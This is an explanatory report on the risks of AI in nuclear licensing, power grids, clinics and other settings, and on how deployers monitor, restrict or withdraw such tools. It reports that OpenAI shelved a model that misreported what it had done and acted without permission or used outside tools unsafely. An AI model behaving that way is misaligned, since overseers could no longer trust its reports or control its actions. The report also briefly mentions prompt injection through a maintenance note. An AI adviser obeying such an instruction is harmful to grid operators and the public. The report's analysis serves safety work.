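In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticise the use of generative AI to speed up nuclear regulation. The institute wants the US government to ban the technology from nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites research on false and overgeneralised answers from language models, and argues that even tiny errors can compromise nuclear safety. Some of that research concerns much older models, but the argument doesn't depend on a high error rate. If each of the 208 pages contained 20 facts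 and the software got 99.9% of them right, about four in total would still be wrong.

A complete ban would also stop AI from doing useful clerical work, such as finding missing sections, which Gordian apparently did well. A narrower rule would let AI draft but require an engineer to trace every safety-related fact to its source. At two minutes each, checking all 4,160 facts would take about 139 hours, which is much longer than a day but less work than a team does in four weeks.

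The department also plans to have an AI agent review the generated documents. The agent could cheaply catch formatting errors and omissions, but it shouldn't replace the engineer's review, because different language models often make the same mistakes. There will be pressure to skip the engineer's slower review. The American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* reports that the United States now allows at most 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design.

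#### Connecting power stations to the grid

PJM operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Before a new power station can connect, PJM has to study its effect on the grid. PJM (2025) announced that it would work on this process with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. Their tool, HyperQ, reads applications of up to 6,000 pages and checks them for signatures, proof of land rights and other requirements. This takes minutes instead of weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article that Google sponsored.

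PJM is now using HyperQ on real applications. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that 715 of 811 proposed projects qualified for study. PJM will evaluate the tool during this cycle, which should end in 2028. To measure its accuracy, PJM could have engineers check a random sample of the applications that HyperQ passed as well as those it flagged. Checking only flagged applications would reveal false alarms but not the problems HyperQ missed.

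Errors in the electrical study matter more than errors in the paperwork, because they could leave a line overloaded or make a developer pay for an unnecessary upgrade. Utility Dive reports that software from another company, Pearl Street, took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken a neighbouring grid operator two years, with "largely similar" results. Whether that is good enough depends on which lines the results differed on.

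Faster studies may also add less electricity than expected. PJM has signed agreements with projects totalling 51 GW, but many have stalled or are waiting for state permits and for equipment, such as transformers, that HyperQ can't supply.

### Advice to control rooms

Evidence on language models in control rooms is limited. Researchers have tested GridMind only in simulations, eGridGPT was a proposal, and California's pilot covers planned maintenance rather than emergencies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, expects machine learning to help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. None of this shows what operators do when a language model gives them bad advice during a storm.

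Grid operators already train on simulators, so researchers could test an AI adviser there without risking a blackout. They could give operators the same emergencies with and without the adviser, and plant some dangerous recommendations. One person's decisions tend to be similar, so if 30 operators each faced ten planted recommendations, the 300 tests would provide less information than 300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same operator, they would be worth about 107 independent tests. If the operators rejected every dangerous recommendation, the true acceptance rate would probably be below 3%.

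The researchers should also test for errors of omission, by including emergencies in which the adviser says nothing.

### Direct control

DeepMind and Google first used AI to recommend settings for cooling data centres, and in 2018 they announced that they had let it control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible changes and chose settings that should save energy. It discarded actions it was uncertain about. The data centre's own control system then checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, who could take over at any time.

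The savings grew from 12% to about 30% over several months. The engineers had limited the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two commercial buildings.

This is good evidence that AI can control industrial equipment usefully, but the AI was a specialised system, not a frontier language model. Cooling also changes slowly enough for conventional equipment to step in, whereas a short circuit on a power line leaves only a fraction of a second to respond.

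Engineers use machine learning to help protect power lines. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults, such as a fallen line that draws too little current to trip ordinary protection. If the AI supplements ordinary protection, customers are no worse off than before when it misses a fault. Replacing that protection is riskier, because a missed fault could then start a fire that the old equipment would have prevented.

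Some people in government seem to want AI to do much more than search a nuclear plant's records. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* quotes Khlaaf objecting to Energy Department slides that, in her view, envisage eliminating human intervention in nuclear plants. The slides aren't a deployment, but a plant that followed them would need a far stronger safety case than one that used AI only for search.

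### How faults in energy systems spread

When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines almost at once. If this overloads a second line, that line may switch off too. On 14 August 2003, a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The operators didn't know the alarms had stopped, and they missed line failures while there was still time to act. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The alarm software only gave operators information, so a company can't assume that an AI adviser is harmless just because it doesn't control anything.

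Serious failures are rare, and a single cause can produce them at many sites. If 100 plants use the same version of a model, they all share any flaw in it. A hundred years of combined operation without a serious failure may mean only that the conditions that expose the flaw have not yet occurred at any plant.

Energy equipment lasts for decades, while AI models may last only a year or two. Suppose a utility replaces the model attached to a transformer every year for 40 years, and each replacement has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault that tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault over that period is about 33%. The utility therefore needs protection that stays in place when the model changes, and engineers who can run the transformer when nobody supports the software any more.

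### Why testing can't supply the proof

Functional safety is safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The international standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four levels of reliability for safety functions. For functions that work continuously or frequently, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system has no more than one dangerous failure in a given number of hours, on average, takes about three times that many hours without one.

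| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Clean test hours needed | Years for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

A company could run 1,000 copies at once and reach 30 million hours in 3.4 years. But it would have to keep the model unchanged throughout, and the copies would have to face a representative range of conditions. Running a thousand systems in mild weather provides little evidence of how they would perform in an ice storm. Engineers can simulate storms, but only the kinds they think to include.

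Conventional safety equipment can't run for 3,400 years before it goes on sale either, so engineers calculate how often its parts fail, analyse what each failure would do and follow strict rules when they write its software. This works because the equipment is simple enough to analyse. Nobody can yet analyse a frontier model this way, so the safety argument has to rely on the equipment around it.

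Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous command once a year. A separate protective device blocks such commands but fails one time in 2,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 2,000 years, or about once in 17.5 million hours. That is within the limit for level 3, which the AI alone would far exceed.

Engineers can also test these claims in a reasonable time. Showing that the AI gives dangerous commands no more than once a year takes about three years without one. Showing that the device fails no more than one time in 2,000 takes about 6,000 trips without a failure, or 100 hours at one trip a minute. Meeting the standard also requires other evidence, such as how people designed and maintained the device.

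The protection depends on the protective device not failing for the same reasons as the AI. If one dangerous command in 100 comes from a broken sensor that also gives the device false readings, a dangerous command gets through about once every 95 years. The device therefore needs its own sensors, its own power supply and settings that the AI can't change.

Hard limits on an AI's actions can make its reliability matter less. If every cooling setting between two temperatures is safe, an AI confined to that range can waste energy but can't overheat the building. Grids are more difficult because actions that are safe separately may be dangerous together. An operator might safely switch off either of two lines, but not both. Fixed limits on each switch are therefore not enough, and the limit has to come from software that checks the state of the whole grid.

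### Applying this to the grid adviser

Use C in the earlier comparison was a hypothetical AI adviser to grid operators, expected to cause one long blackout every 100 years. Showing by testing alone that the rate is this low would take 300 years without such a blackout. The adviser's benefit would disappear if the true rate were one every 25 years, and even ruling out that rate would take 75 years without one. The company should instead divide the path from bad advice to blackout into steps it can measure.

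The first requirement is that the AI adviser can't reach the controls. It receives a copy of the grid's data through a one-way link out of the grid's systems, and an operator enters any command separately. Conventional engineering software then checks the command before any equipment moves, and the equipment does nothing if the command fails the check. The grid's automatic protection stays unchanged.

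The figures below are invented too.

| Step | Assumption | Dangerous events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser makes a recommendation | 10 a year are dangerous | 10 |
| The operator reviews it | Rejects 80% of dangerous ones | 2 |
| Engineering software checks the command | Blocks 99% of the rest | 0.02 |
| Protection and spare capacity contain the fault | Succeed 9 times in 10 | 0.002 |

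On these assumptions, the adviser would cause a blackout once in 500 years. The company can estimate the adviser's error rate by running it for several months without showing its advice to operators. The company can also measure the operators' error rate in a simulator, and give the engineering software 300 dangerous commands to see whether it blocks them all.

The weakest assumption is probably that the checks are independent. Suppose the adviser and the engineering software both use an outdated map of the grid, so the software blocks only half of the dangerous commands. This would cause a blackout once in ten years, a much higher rate than the one at which blackouts would cancel out the benefit. Before launch, an engineer should deliberately add errors to the shared map and see what happens.

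This calculation covers only bad recommendations. The adviser could also fail to report a real emergency, as FirstEnergy's alarms did. Operators should therefore keep their existing alarms, get a clear signal when the adviser stops working, and regularly practise working without it.

Attackers could still influence the adviser's recommendations through hidden instructions, for example in a maintenance note. The company also has to protect the information given to the adviser, because a detailed diagram of the grid would be useful to an attacker for years. If the model runs on an outside developer's computers, the company should find out exactly which data leave its network. Running the model on site would reduce this risk, but might mean using a less capable one.

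### What regulators and security agencies advise

#### Electricity grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its cybersecurity standards cover computer systems, with or without AI, whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI adviser that people rely on in emergencies could meet this test, while software that helps write next year's maintenance plan probably wouldn't.

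NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. The paper isn't a binding standard, so a utility that wants to put a language model in its control room will have to decide for itself how much evidence of safety is enough.

#### Nuclear plants

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance. They recommend using the simplest suitable technology and having conventional systems limit what the AI can do.

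The regulators sort uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does by itself. An AI that helps design a safety system can cause great harm, but engineers have time to check its work. An AI that controls a reactor leaves them much less time to check, so either it must work properly or something more robust must contain its failures.

In their best example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine, which then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each turbine shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, so its safety systems have to work more often than they should. A company that labelled the AI "maintenance planning" and assumed it was harmless would miss this hazard.

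The regulators also say that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control panel circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but can't do this with a neural network. Automation bias could then leave the plant without an effective human backup.

The joint paper is neither a regulation nor official guidance, and later work has mostly filled in details. In October 2024, the NRC, the American regulator, published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas needing clarification. A company can therefore apply under the existing rules, though a language model might not satisfy them in a safety role. The NRC is now working with French and German organisations on ways for regulators to use language software themselves, for example to analyse incident reports from plants.

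In April 2026, an international exercise called RegLab reported on a hypothetical AI that looks for anomalies in a nuclear plant's live data. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the discussions between regulators, operators and technology companies. The participants concluded that when the safety stakes are high, an AI's explanation of its output isn't enough, and the plant still needs several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. They also recommended developing standards for verifying AI.

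#### Industrial control systems

Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. They think such models fit more naturally in business networks, working on data exported from the equipment.

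The advice is voluntary but practical. CISA and its partners recommend:

- sending data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it
- having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines
- training staff to check its output against other sensors
- asking suppliers which products contain AI and whether the operator can switch it off

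The agencies also warn against relying too much on human approval. When an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before an operator knows about it. Before buying AI, a company should consider whether an established technology would do the job.

### AI companies as buyers of power

AI companies have a stake in the advice they give on energy, because they need enormous amounts of it. PJM expects demand in its region to grow by up to 70 GW by 2038, largely because of data centres and other very large customers. Google's sister project supplies PJM's software, and Google's head of data centre energy took part in a PJM briefing for journalists. Google and everyone else in the region who needs electricity will benefit if power stations connect sooner.

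Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the US government to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. He also asked for faster environmental permits and more use of AI to review applications, which OpenAI is already working on with the national laboratories. OpenAI could therefore help supply the software used to review permits for power stations that its own data centres need.

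The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* describes a similar conflict in nuclear energy. It argues that AI companies' demand for power is pushing the government to approve reactors too quickly, when developing one often takes 10 to 20 years. Microsoft, which helped with the Gordian test, also runs data centres. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose customers need power for its chips, has invested in Atomic Canyon.

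A financial interest doesn't make a tool unsafe. HyperQ may well find missing signatures accurately, and faster permits could help replace old fossil-fuel plants. But natural gas makes up about half of the capacity in PJM's new group of projects, so faster connections won't necessarily make electricity cleaner. A company that counts clean energy among its benefits should subtract the emissions and costs of its own electricity demand from those benefits.

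An AI that saved 2% of the electricity on a 100 GW grid would save 2 GW, a very good result. OpenAI's first six announced Stargate sites, its giant data centre projects, add up to nearly 7 GW of demand.

Data centres can also endanger the grid directly. If a large one suddenly switches to its own backup power, generators produce more electricity than customers are using. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert after large customers' demand dropped or swung sharply within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says grid companies must carry out seven actions in areas such as modelling, monitoring and protection. A related guideline is voluntary, but NERC plans to file binding standards by the end of 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*.

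OpenAI says it designs its data centres to use less power when the grid is short of supply. This could help a great deal if the grid operator controls or knows the timing, but an unannounced drop of the same size could cause the problem NERC describes. An AI company that wants to advise control rooms could start by giving grid operators accurate models of how its own data centres behave during a fault.

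Agencies and grid operators that buy AI from these companies can limit the conflict. An independent engineer should measure the tool's errors and check whether it is more lenient with projects that would supply the supplier's own data centres. The contract should also bar the supplier from using confidential applications for its own energy purchases. The applications that HyperQ reads can include a power developer's land rights, plans and financing, which would help a company negotiating to buy that developer's electricity.

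## Monitoring after release and deciding to restrict or withdraw

A hospital that approves an AI tool has accepted an estimate of how often the tool will fail. That estimate may be wrong from the start, or become wrong as patients change, staff check the tool's output less carefully, or the developer replaces the model. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring the failure rate, and it should decide in advance which results would make it restrict the tool or switch it off.

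### What to watch, and who can see it

| What to watch | Who usually sees it | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Whoever receives them | Hours to weeks | People who never learn that the advice was wrong |
| A sample of conversations | Developer, or a deployer that keeps them | Days | What people did afterwards |
| Outcomes, such as return visits or exam results | Deployer | Days to months | Whether the AI was the cause |
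| Near misses | Users and reviewers | The same day | Mistakes nobody caught |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Mostly the developer | Days | Purposes that people don't mention |

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist refuses to supply.

Developers mostly see conversations and deployers mostly see outcomes, so neither can monitor alone. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning, and he reaches hospital at dawn with a damaged heart. The developer has a record of a polite conversation that ended with him saying thank you, while the hospital sees one of many patients who came late. Neither has a reason to investigate unless the hospital asks such patients whether they consulted an AI and, with their consent, tells the developer. For a tool used inside a clinic, the developer and the clinic can link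 their records of each encounter with a shared number instead of the patient's name.

Developers can see patterns that no single deployer could. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in the autumn. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That 0.002% is only about five conversations, so the true rate could be a third as high or more than twice as high. The conversations also can't show whether anybody missed a registration deadline.

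Use can change quickly too. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People mostly wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote. A company that had tested its chatbot only on questions about famous candidates would have missed this use.

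### What an outside test found before the election

Outsiders can test a chatbot without seeing anyone's conversations. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven chatbots answer voters' questions, which NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the error rates as one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

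Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Even if Anthropic is right, its reply should worry deployers, because they use that interface. A safeguard in the developer's own app may be missing from a product that a school or clinic builds on the same model, so the deployer needs to send test questions through its own product.

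In its December review, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. Both this claim and the test could be accurate, since an answer can link to the election office and still give the wrong date.

A correction doesn't help voters who have already missed a deadline. A developer could have set a rule in September that the chatbot would stop giving dates and refer people to the election office if more than 2% of sampled answers about deadlines were wrong. People would lose a little convenience, but the chatbot could still discuss candidates.

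### Setting an alarm

Suppose a clinic network uses an AI tool in 5,000 encounters a month and has accepted that 2% of them will involve wrong advice. These figures are invented. The network should expect 100 failures a month, but the number will vary by chance. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 10

About two-thirds of months will therefore have between 90 and 110 failures. The network might set an alarm at 130, three standard deviations above the average. If nothing changes, the alarm would go off by chance in about one month in 500.

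Keeping false alarms this rare makes the alarm slower to detect a real increase in failures. If the failure rate rises to 2.6%, the average becomes 130 failures a month, and the alarm has only about a 50% chance of going off in any one month. It has about a one in eight chance of not going off for three months, during which patients would experience 90 more failures than the network had accepted.

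| Alarm | False alarms at a 2% failure rate | Chance of catching a rise to 2.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 130 failures in a month | 1 month in 500 | 51% |
| 120 failures in a month | 1 month in 37 | 82% |
| 350 failures in three months | 1 quarter in 400 | 98%, once the rise has lasted three months |
| 20 failures in a monthly sample of 500 encounters | 1 month in 300 | 4% |

The network could use more than one threshold, starting an investigation at 120 and restricting the tool at 130. The lower threshold would trigger a needless investigation about once every three years. A three-month total would catch slower changes.

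The last row is the most realistic for many clinics, because they can count only the failures that someone finds. If reviewers read only a tenth of the records, they will almost always miss a rise of this size in any one month. Complaints are no substitute for review, since people may complain less because they have given up.

Real counts also vary more than the formula predicts. A flu season or a group of new clinicians can change them even if the AI stays the same. If the true standard deviation were 15, the alarm at 130 would go off by chance about one month in 40. The network should check its thresholds against several months of its own records.

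### Rarer and graver harm

Counting works much worse for severe injuries. Suppose they happen in one encounter in 10,000, or about once every two months. A rule that paused the tool after any injury would pause it in 39% of months even if the injury rate had not changed. The network could instead count injuries over a year, when it would expect six, and set an alarm at 12. That alarm would catch a doubling of the rate only 54% of the time, after about a dozen people had been hurt.

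The network should therefore investigate each severe injury immediately, and pause the tool if the same cause could injure someone else before staff can block it. Counts can still help if organisations share them. Twenty networks of this size would together expect ten injuries a month. If that rate doubled, an alarm set at 20 injuries a month would detect the change within one month about half the time.

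Near misses can provide similar numbers without anyone being hurt. If clinicians catch 20 dangerous errors for every one that injures a patient, a single network will record about ten near misses a month. But near misses can also fall because clinicians have stopped checking the advice, in which case more errors will reach patients. The network can plant errors to test whether clinicians are still catching them. For an AI that advises grid operators, the equivalent is to count the dangerous commands that the engineering software blocks, rather than wait for blackouts.

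### When the model changes

A new model means revising the safety case, but it doesn't make all the old evidence worthless.

| Evidence | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| How users describe their problems, and what they do without the AI | Mostly still valid |
| Tests of a separate filter or safety device | Valid if nobody changed it, but the new model may produce output that the filter can't recognise |
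| How many of the AI's errors reviewers catch | Doubtful, because the new errors may be harder to notice |
| The AI's error rates | Out of date, so the deployer needs new tests |
| A trial that measured outcomes | Useful evidence about the way of working, but weaker evidence about the new model |

A more capable model can still be worse for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead without permission or using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

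OpenAI found these problems in internal tests before release, when they are easiest to deal with. Its users kept the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out the same month. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the decision concerned only the planned update. For a hospital agent that books follow-up scans, reporting completed work honestly matters far more than writing better. A deployer should retest each hazard separately, because a higher overall score could hide a decline like this one.

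The AI should also be retested after changes to its instructions, the records it can read, the people who use it or the professional guideline it relies on. Some changes are not announced, so a deployer can run the same 200 questions every night and have somebody investigate any sudden shift in the answers.

Developers reassess their models too, but for different purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns severe risks and says the company may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception is of little use to a clinic that plans to keep using the old model for another year.

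The deployer needs the supplier's cooperation to stay on an old version. Developers commonly sell dated versions of a model that don't change, but they eventually retire them. A contract can require, for example, six months' notice before they do. During that time, the deployer can run the new version on the same encounters as the old one, without showing anyone its advice, and compare the two. Moving 1% of encounters to the new version gives limited information. If that 1% is 50 encounters a month, an alarm set at four failures would go off about three-quarters of the time if the failure rate rose from 2% to 10%, but hardly ever if it rose to 2.6%.

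A deployer can also keep its own copy of an open-weight model, a model whose weights the developer lets others download. No supplier can then take it away, but the deployer has to maintain it. An old version may also be unsafe, because its training data won't include recent information, such as a drug warning issued last month, and attackers may have found ways around its safeguards.

### Choices short of withdrawal

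After an alarm, the people who chose the tool will have reasons to explain it away. Rules they agreed on earlier make this harder. In 2023, the UK government described a similar practice for frontier developers, who would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to a response at each one and be ready to pause.

The clinic network's rules might look like this. The thresholds are again invented.

| Step | Trigger | What would reverse it |
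|---|---|---|
| Add review, with a second clinician checking drug advice | 130 failures in a month | Two months below 120 |
| Pause one feature, such as suggested doses | Two wrong doses with the same cause | A fix that passes new tests based on those errors |
| Narrow the users, for instance to adult patients | Failures above 4% in one group over three months | A separate test with that group |
| Lower the role from recommending to checking | Clinicians catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | More than 90% in two later exercises |
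| Restore the old model | Any alarm in the month after an update | The new model passes a full retest |
| Withdraw the tool | A severe injury could happen again and no smaller step would prevent it | A new safety case |

The right step depends on the cause. Adding a reviewer won't help much if the existing reviewers are already too busy to read the advice, and limiting who can use the system won't help if the failures are spread evenly across users.

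#### Waymo's freeway rides

Driving is an unusually clear case of restriction. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a good injury record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

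In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. Self Driving Cars 360 describes 13 incidents from the company's recall documents, including seven cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and began resuming them in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The DMV also cited a car that had tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

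Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the DMV was acting on near misses. I think it was right to do so, because the crash record is an average over all kinds of driving, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a car meets road workers in a closed lane. The problem also came back after the spring's changes, which showed that Waymo hadn't fixed its cause. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions.

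One cause may have been a safeguard against a different danger. According to the federal recall report, quoted by the Miami Herald, the cars could enter construction zones because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

The restriction could cause injuries if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers. The DMV would need crash rates for freeways alone to estimate how many. But the DMV limited the possible harm by letting Waymo keep operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

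The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition would be clearer if it included a number. For example, if the cars encountered closed lanes 3,000 times in varied conditions and never wrongly entered one, that would suggest they make this error in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters.

California has set some other rules for driverless cars in advance. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

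#### Character.AI and minors

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November and would have a two-hour daily limit until then. Families had sued the company over the deaths of teenagers, and it also cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change. An earlier trigger for restricting access, such as a set number of conversations in which a child mentioned self-harm and got no help, could have led the company to act before it came under outside pressure.

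A year later, in October 2026, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. The order of events doesn't show that the limits on minors caused it. The bankruptcy still matters to schools and clinics, because a supplier can run out of money at a time that has nothing to do with safety.

### Reporting incidents

Laws require some organisations to report serious failures, but the duties differ in who must report and what counts.

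| Law | Who reports | What they report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU medical device law | Manufacturer | Serious incidents involving a device | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
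| US medical device rules | Hospital | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| California's frontier AI law | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

For medical devices, the EU AI Act leaves most incident reports to device law, so that manufacturers don't report the same injury twice.

OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then investigates the cause and checks whether the law requires a report. CIO Dive links this framework to California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both focus on very large risks. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot's advice injures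 one person and the chatbot isn't legally a medical device, its developer may not have to report the injury under any of the American rules in the table.

Near misses usually fall outside these laws too, and so do many failures in education, such as a tutor that teaches less than a textbook would. A contract can cover some of these cases. The clinic could promise to report every near miss to the developer within two days, and the developer could promise to warn the clinic when another customer finds a dangerous fault. Staff will report more if managers don't use the reports to punish them.

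### When people depend on the service

Switching off an AI that was helping also harms people. If AI Consult prevents one treatment error in every 14 visits, as it did in Nairobi, a clinic network with 1,000 visits a day that paused it for a week would make about 500 more errors, though few of them would probably change whether the patient recovered. Since the alarm that prompts a pause may be false, this is a reason to prefer the smallest step that removes the danger.

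People may also do worse after a withdrawal than before they had the AI. Clinicians who have relied on red warnings for two years may check drug interactions on their own less carefully than they once did. The network can test for this by running occasional sessions without the tool, which also gives staff practice for an outage.

Withdrawing a model can be a personal loss for some users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion or a way of working, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. A sudden withdrawal could be much harder on a lonely teenager or someone in despair. Sudden school bans can cause a milder version of this problem for pupils who rely on AI to translate or explain lessons.

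An immediate danger may leave no time to warn users before a service closes. Even then, a symptom chatbot can show the emergency number and a nurse line instead of a blank page, and a companion app can direct users to human help. If the closure is planned, the deployer can first stop accepting new users, then give existing users several months before the service ends and let them take their records with them.

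Those records need protection too. After Character.AI's bankruptcy, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that adults' data will move to the buyer, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.
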